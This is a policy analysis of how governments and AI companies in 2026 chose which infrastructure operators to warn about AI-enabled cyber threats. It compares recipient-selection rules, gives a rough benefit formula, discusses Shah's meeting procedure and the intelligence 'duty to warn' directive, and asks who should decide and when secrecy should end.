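An alert's end date should apply only to temporary work, such as extra monitoring. An operator that has taken a controller off the internet should leave it off even after the alert ends. CISA's Shields Up campaign blurred the distinction between temporary and permanent measures.

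### Does this apply to trained security staff?

Security staff may be more or less prone to warning fatigue than households. They can check technical claims and are paid to read warnings, but they also get far more of them. The counties that Lim and colleagues studied averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years, while a busy security team may see that many alerts in a morning. The finding that the number of warnings made no difference may not hold at that rate.

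The cost of responding also affects whether people keep heeding warnings. A family can usually shelter from a tornado for a few minutes at almost no expense, while a factory may have to stop production. A manager who loses $200,000 to a false alarm is likely to become more sceptical of warnings than a family that spends an evening in the basement.

LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment is closer to an operator's position, because the students had to pay for precautions from a budget. But they found out each night whether the roads had frozen, while a security manager may never learn whether a precaution stopped an attack or no attack was coming. This makes it harder for managers to learn from experience which warnings to trust, so officials have more reason to publish what happened after earlier ones.

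The 2009 task force judged that the colour-coded alerts had worked reasonably well for institutions but had failed the public. Police forces and companies could write a plan for each colour in advance, which few households would do.

In Trainor and colleagues' survey, households without a family emergency plan also had less than half the odds of taking protective action compared with households that had one. More cautious people are more likely to make plans, so the plan may not explain the whole difference. Still, an operator that has already decided which systems it would disconnect, and who can give the order at night, has much less to work out when a warning arrives.

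## How should government choose whom to alert?

Officials can send general advice to everyone, but they do not have enough staff to call every operator, and they cannot publish some of what they know. They therefore have to choose who gets calls and secret information first. In 2026, governments and AI companies used several different rules to make this choice, mostly without announcing them.

### Five rules for choosing recipients

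Bessent and Powell began with operators whose collapse would do the most harm. The section 9 list and NSM-22 follow the same reasoning, that a few failures could cause much of the damage to a country and that senior officials have time to brief only a few people. But many of these operators would find out anyway. Large banks, for example, employ people to read announcements like Anthropic's.

Anthropic began with the companies that could fix the flaws, because one repair can protect many customers. Gold Eagle, which is meant to pass checked findings to software makers, partly follows the same rule. A small group of engineers is also less likely to leak a secret than a large group of executives. But the rule does not help with dangers that have no patch, and operators still have to install the patches that exist. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds told the White House in November that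 testing and installing patches "can take weeks or months" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A power plant operator who first learns of a flaw on the day the patch is released has had no chance to plan a shutdown.

The August warning about Siemens controllers was for the most exposed operators, whatever their size. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports giving such operators money and expertise. It expects power plants and water utilities with old control systems to improve slowly because they often lack "money, urgency, and technical expertise". These operators are also the least likely to hear of a danger on their own. However, the same shortages can leave them unable to act on a warning, and officials may not know who they are. Choosing operators by exposure also helps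 little when the warning is about a general capability, because almost every operator is then exposed.

The Five Eyes agencies in June and the NCSC in December each warned everyone at once. Nobody had to draw up a list of recipients, and a small bank could read the advice on the same day as a large one. This works well if the message contains nothing that helps attackers. But advice meant for both banks and water plants is usually vague, and many small operators never see it.

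Staged notification means alerting successively larger groups. The best argument for it is that it gives defenders time to prepare before attackers learn anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that Congress set up a system to give defenders as much time as possible before a dangerous capability becomes public or leaks. The June 2026 executive order also works in stages, with the government getting a model first, then trusted partners, and later the public.

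When warnings go out in stages, the last group has the least time to prepare, though it often needs the most. If criminals will have a similar model in six months and the early groups keep the warning to themselves for four, a small utility in the last group has two months to find money, hire a contractor and replace a controller. A stage can also drag on if nobody sets an end date. Banks in the euro area were still waiting for access to Mythos in July, three months after the first American companies got it.

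### A simple measure of benefit

A rough calculation can help officials compare operators:

benefit of a warning = harm if attacked × chance of a successful attack × share of that chance the warning removes

The table works this out for a bank and a water utility. The numbers are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Recipient | Harm if attacked | Chance of a successful attack | Share the warning removes | Benefit |
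|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 100 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Water utility, warning only | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Water utility, warning and help | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

An attack on the bank would do ten times as much harm, but the utility's expected loss is higher, 5 units compared with 2. The bank still benefits more from a warning alone because the bank can act on it. If an engineer's help raised the utility's last figure above 0.32, the utility would benefit more than the bank.

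That last figure is the easiest to overestimate, because it should exclude anything the operator would have done without the warning. In the 2016 experiment with WordPress sites, the notices removed only about 3% of the risk that would otherwise have remained. At that rate, a plain warning to the utility would score 0.15, not 1.0. The bank's score may also be too high. If its security team would have acted on Anthropic's public announcement, and a private briefing removed only another tenth of the risk, the briefing would score 0.2.

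Officials also need to consider how much work each warning takes. An email takes almost none, so they can send one to both operators without ranking them. But suppose a specialist needs one day to brief the bank and four days to help the utility. The help adds 2.0 to the benefit of a plain warning, or 0.5 per day of work, which is less than the bank's 1.6, so the bank would come first after all. If the specialist instead spent those four days helping a contractor that maintains equipment for 20 such utilities, and all of them improved as much, the benefit would be 40, or 10 per day, so the contractor should come before both.

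### What the measure leaves out

The formula leaves out the risk of leaks. To include it, officials can multiply the chance that a recipient leaks the secret by the harm a leak would do, then subtract the result from the benefit of telling that recipient. If the chance is 0.1% and the harm is 1,200 units, each extra recipient adds 1.2 units of expected harm. Telling the bank is still worthwhile, with a net benefit of 0.4, but telling the utility is not, unless it also gets help. If the message contains only general advice, a leak does no harm and both should have it.

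It also scores each operator separately, so it misses failures that spread. If the utility supplies a hospital, the harm might be 40 units rather than 10. A plain warning would be worth 4.0, more than twice the bank's score. If many utilities failed in the same week, the harm could exceed the sum of their separate scores.

Fairness is harder to put into the formula. If officials measure harm by lost income, a poor town's water supply will count for less than a rich town's. Counting the people affected instead would avoid that problem but would still put small towns last. Officials could reasonably guarantee every operator the basic advice and use the scores only to allocate briefings and engineers. They would also need to watch for warnings that give one company an advantage over its competitors.

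The inputs are uncertain too. If the bank's chance of a successful attack is between 1% and 4%, its score is between 0.8 and 3.2, a range that includes the utility's score both with and without help. The measure is therefore useful only when scores differ widely, as they do between the contractor and a single utility. CSIS wants the government to build a better system for tracking breaches and to publish trends every quarter, which would help officials estimate more reliably how often attacks succeed.

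### How the rules would have worked in 2026

The table shows whom officials might have put first under each rule in the three main cases.

| Rule | Banks and Mythos, April | Encryption, December | Siemens controllers, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful failure first | The largest banks, power companies and hospital groups | Military networks, telephone companies and payment systems | Large power, water and chemical companies |
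| Those who can fix it first | Makers of shared software, including systems for small banks | Cloud companies, browser makers and makers of long-lived equipment | Siemens and maintenance contractors |
| Most exposed first | Banks and suppliers with old or poorly monitored systems | Owners of devices they cannot update, and likely targets of foreign spies | Anyone with an outdated controller on the internet |
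| Everyone at once | Every regulated firm | Every organisation that uses encryption | Every owner of an industrial controller |
| In stages | Software makers, then large operators, then the public | Equipment makers, then large operators, then the public | Little use, since attacks had begun |

The rules produced very different lists in April. JPMorgan was the only Glasswing launch partner whose chief was also among the bank chiefs officials invited to the Treasury. Neither group is known to have included the firms that run accounts for small banks, though those firms would probably score well on the benefit measure.

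For warnings about encryption, the main difference is between organisations with valuable secrets, such as telephone companies, and makers of long-lived equipment. Equipment makers need to know which algorithm is weak so they can change their designs, while telephone companies mainly need to know how urgently to act.

The disagreement about size is sharpest in the controller case, because a ranking by harm puts small utilities near the bottom even if their controllers are exposed. But the agencies had little reason to choose among operators. The attackers were already exploiting known weaknesses, so withholding the advice from some operators would have protected nobody. The agencies could have used any time they had for phone calls to reach contractors and the owners of the most dangerous devices.

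### Shah's procedure for official meetings

Shah proposed the most detailed procedure in the Yale Journal on Regulation, in response to the bank meeting. He wants the Treasury, CISA and the bank regulators to issue joint guidance with four parts:

- **Conditions for calling a meeting.** Officials would need a credible technical assessment that a model is much better at finding or exploiting flaws than earlier tools. They would also need evidence that someone had used it on software that supervised institutions run, and would have to decide that their usual channels were inadequate.
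- **Required attendance.** The most senior executive of each institution would have to attend in person. The list would include at least the systemically important banks, other financial companies with that status, and major energy and healthcare organisations that officials choose by exposure.
- **A written summary.** Officials would send one to those who attended by a set deadline and keep it confidential.
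- **Duties on those who attend.** Each organisation would pass the summary to the board committee responsible for risk, record how it analysed the warning, and include the findings in its regular assessments of cyber risk.

The conditions would serve as guidance, so officials could call a meeting even if the conditions were not met, or decline to call one if they were.

Shah points to two earlier cases in which written rules replaced informal practice. In 2021 US bank regulators adopted a rule on reporting cyber incidents after years of informal coordination. After the Colonial Pipeline attack that year, the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency directives and then spent two years revising them because the procedures were not specific enough. He thinks the April meeting needs written rules even more, because there was no public incident that a court or a bank could examine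 for itself.

Officials might object that written records can end up in court, look like precedents and limit what supervisors do later. Shah replies that officials had already lost much of that freedom by holding the meeting. The executives left knowing the message was important, and their lawyers had to work out what it required without the agencies' help. If officials write nothing down, people will interpret the message from private accounts that officials can't check or correct.

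His reply is persuasive about meetings that do take place. Bessent later said that the executives happened to be in town, which shows how quickly accounts of an unrecorded meeting can diverge. But officials who dislike records could make separate phone calls instead of holding a meeting, so the guidance should cover any private warning to an operator about AI capabilities.

The list of required attendees also leaves out water utilities, telephone companies and software suppliers, and a chief executive is often the wrong person to receive technical advice. Shah relies on the legal privilege for bank examinations to keep the summary confidential, but that privilege may not protect a copy held by a hospital, which no bank regulator supervises. The third condition might also have ruled out much of the April meeting, because Canadian and British regulators reached whole industries through their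 usual channels.

### Published rules for early access

Other proposals deal with who gets a powerful model early, which raises many of the same questions. In a paper for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees argue that AI companies should not make that choice alone. They write that no single company knows what equipment every sector uses, so whole sectors may go unprotected. Glasswing's narrow list of launch partners supports their point.

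One proposal would set public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, how access expands, who coordinates it and who enforces the terms. Organisations would be eligible if their failure would harm the country or if their technology puts them in a good position to find important flaws. Access would then widen in stages, and the flaws would stay secret.

Published criteria would let an excluded utility see whether officials had judged it unimportant or overlooked it. Comcast would probably qualify under these criteria, so its employees have a stake in them, but that doesn't weaken the case for publishing them. The paper names several existing bodies that could run the scheme, including the federal agencies responsible for each sector, but does not choose between them.

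### The duty to warn

US intelligence agencies already have a written obligation to warn people in danger. *Duty to Warn*, a directive that James Clapper signed in July 2015 as head of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), applies when an agency obtains credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and it includes threats against institutions and places of business. The directive is still on ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

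The procedure has several features that would suit warnings about AI:

- One senior officer confirms that the information is credible and specific, and a different officer decides whether to waive the duty.
- If it is unclear whether a threat is serious enough, the agency should warn, provided none of the listed exceptions applies.
- Where possible, the agency writes an unclassified passage that it can give to the person at risk.
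- The agency keeps records of its warnings and of its reasons for not giving one.
- If agencies disagree, they try to settle the matter at a low level. The heads of the agencies can take a deadlock to the director of national intelligence.

An agency need not warn a victim who already knows of the threat, or someone it reasonably believes to be, for example, a terrorist or drug trafficker. It also need not warn if it has no reasonable way to deliver the warning, or if warning would unduly endanger American personnel, sources or operations. Congress has since added a reporting rule for imminent threats to Americans inside the United States. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3374*, an agency that warns of such a threat must immediately notify the FBI, which must keep a record.

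emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised the obvious question soon after the directive appeared. The published text does not mention cyberattacks. A plot to kill patients by shutting down a hospital's equipment might qualify, but a plan to steal its data would not. A capability warning would normally fail the test twice, because it involves no specific threat and no particular victim.

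Congress or the president could write a similar duty for AI. An agency with credible evidence of a new danger to a type of operator would have to warn those operators, or the companies that maintain their systems, unless a listed exception applied. The exceptions could include cases where operators already know about the danger, where they could do nothing useful about it, or where the warning would help attackers more than defenders. Officials would still judge each case, but they would have to record a reason for not giving a warning.

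The exception for intelligence operations would need tighter limits. An agency using a weakness in encryption to read foreign messages could argue that almost any warning would endanger that work. The 2015 directive has a different officer decide on waivers, but both officers work for the same agency. When a weakness affects thousands of companies, the officer who approves a waiver should work outside that agency. Nobody can enforce the directive in court, and an AI duty could also copy that flaw. A utility that never got a warning would then have to rely on an inspector or Congress to find out why.

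### Who should decide?

Each body involved in the 2026 decisions has its own interests. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so a weakness in encryption can be useful to it. The Treasury has reason to avoid alarming markets. CISA's job is to help operators, but it depends on others for access to new models. An AI company knows the most about its own discovery, but announcing it could attract customers or lead to lawsuits.

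The companies and the government made the December decisions together. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". Neither the companies nor the agencies have described any role infrastructure operators played in those decisions.

The NSA has the strongest claim to lead on technical questions. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The administration, he says, has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the cooperation over encryption was sensible. The White House's June order expressly gave no authority to require licensing or approval of new models. If VandeHei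 is right, officials have much more influence than the published rules suggest.

A single decision-maker would at least reduce confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how seemingly mixed messages in early December made it hard even for security experts to judge the danger. The companies and the administration then coordinated their statements of December 5, and an American official added that "bank accounts are not being drained". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, issued a statement that day in his role as head of the White House AI task force.

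Clayton is an awkward choice to settle disputes about warnings, because the director of national intelligence oversees the NSA. If CISA wanted to tell equipment makers about a weakness and the NSA wanted to keep it secret, an official responsible for intelligence would decide the appeal. The national cyber director, whose office is also in the White House, would be a better choice. That office does not break codes, and the June order already gives it a part in the clearinghouse and in deciding which models count as dangerous. It is not fully independent, though, since it answers to the same president and joined the NSA and CISA in their December 2 statement.

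A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, receive reports about dangerous capabilities and pass them on. The bureau would have less reason than the NSA to keep a weakness secret, but it has no long-standing ties with water utilities or hospitals. The proposal also draws on the existing system of sector agencies, which could supply those contacts.

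Gold Eagle has not settled how government should choose whom to alert. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* reports that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage Gold Eagle together, so it is unclear who would be accountable for leaving an operator out.

The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center could establish what a model can do, while CISA and the sector agencies propose whom to tell. The national cyber director could then resolve any disagreement within a few days. The main objection is that another step would cause delay. Officials could avoid most of the delay by publishing harmless advice at once and debating only the secret details.

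Whoever decides will also need facts from sources besides the AI company. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that AI companies and auditors they select do almost all the independent testing. Chris Painter, who runs the testing group METR, told Congress that OpenAI tightly controls who can test its unreleased models. Testers may publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but confidentiality agreements restrict what else they can discuss. Cantwell and Rounds want federal laboratories, universities and other qualified testers to do more of this work. The administration says it has reached a testing agreement with the leading companies but has not published it, so operators cannot tell whether it requires anyone to warn them.

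### When should the secrecy end?

Secrecy about a warning can end in stages. In December the public learned that there was a weakness, and three days later learned which companies had found it. The names of the affected algorithms might stay secret until equipment makers have changed their designs. The mathematics of the attack may need to stay secret until almost nobody relies on the old encryption.

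Officials could set a separate date for each of these when they first decide to withhold it. The information would become public on that date unless a senior official outside the agency that wanted it withheld signed an extension and gave reasons. The terrorism alerts introduced in 2011 applied a similar rule to warnings, which expired unless officials justified extending them. Automatically publishing the attack itself would be too risky, so its date should trigger a review instead.

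Some events should also bring the review forward, such as a leak, an attack that uses the weakness, a second laboratory's discovery of it or the release of a much more capable model. Otherwise a review every three months seems reasonable, since a 5% monthly chance of rediscovery adds up to about 14% over that time.

Someone outside the agencies also needs to check whether the reviews are serious. Cleared staff from congressional committees or an inspector general could read the classified reasons. The government could also publish how many warnings it had delayed and for how long, without describing any of them, as it did for the number of software flaws it disclosed in 2023.

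The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announced a subcommittee hearing for December 10, 2026 on AI, encryption risks and the country's readiness for a major incident. The four listed witnesses included the head of the industrial security company Dragos and the director of a coalition for the security of industrial equipment, but nobody from the NSA, the Treasury, CISA or an AI company. The witnesses could explain what operators needed to know. To learn who decided what to tell operators before December 2, the committee would have to question the NSA and the AI companies, probably in a closed session.
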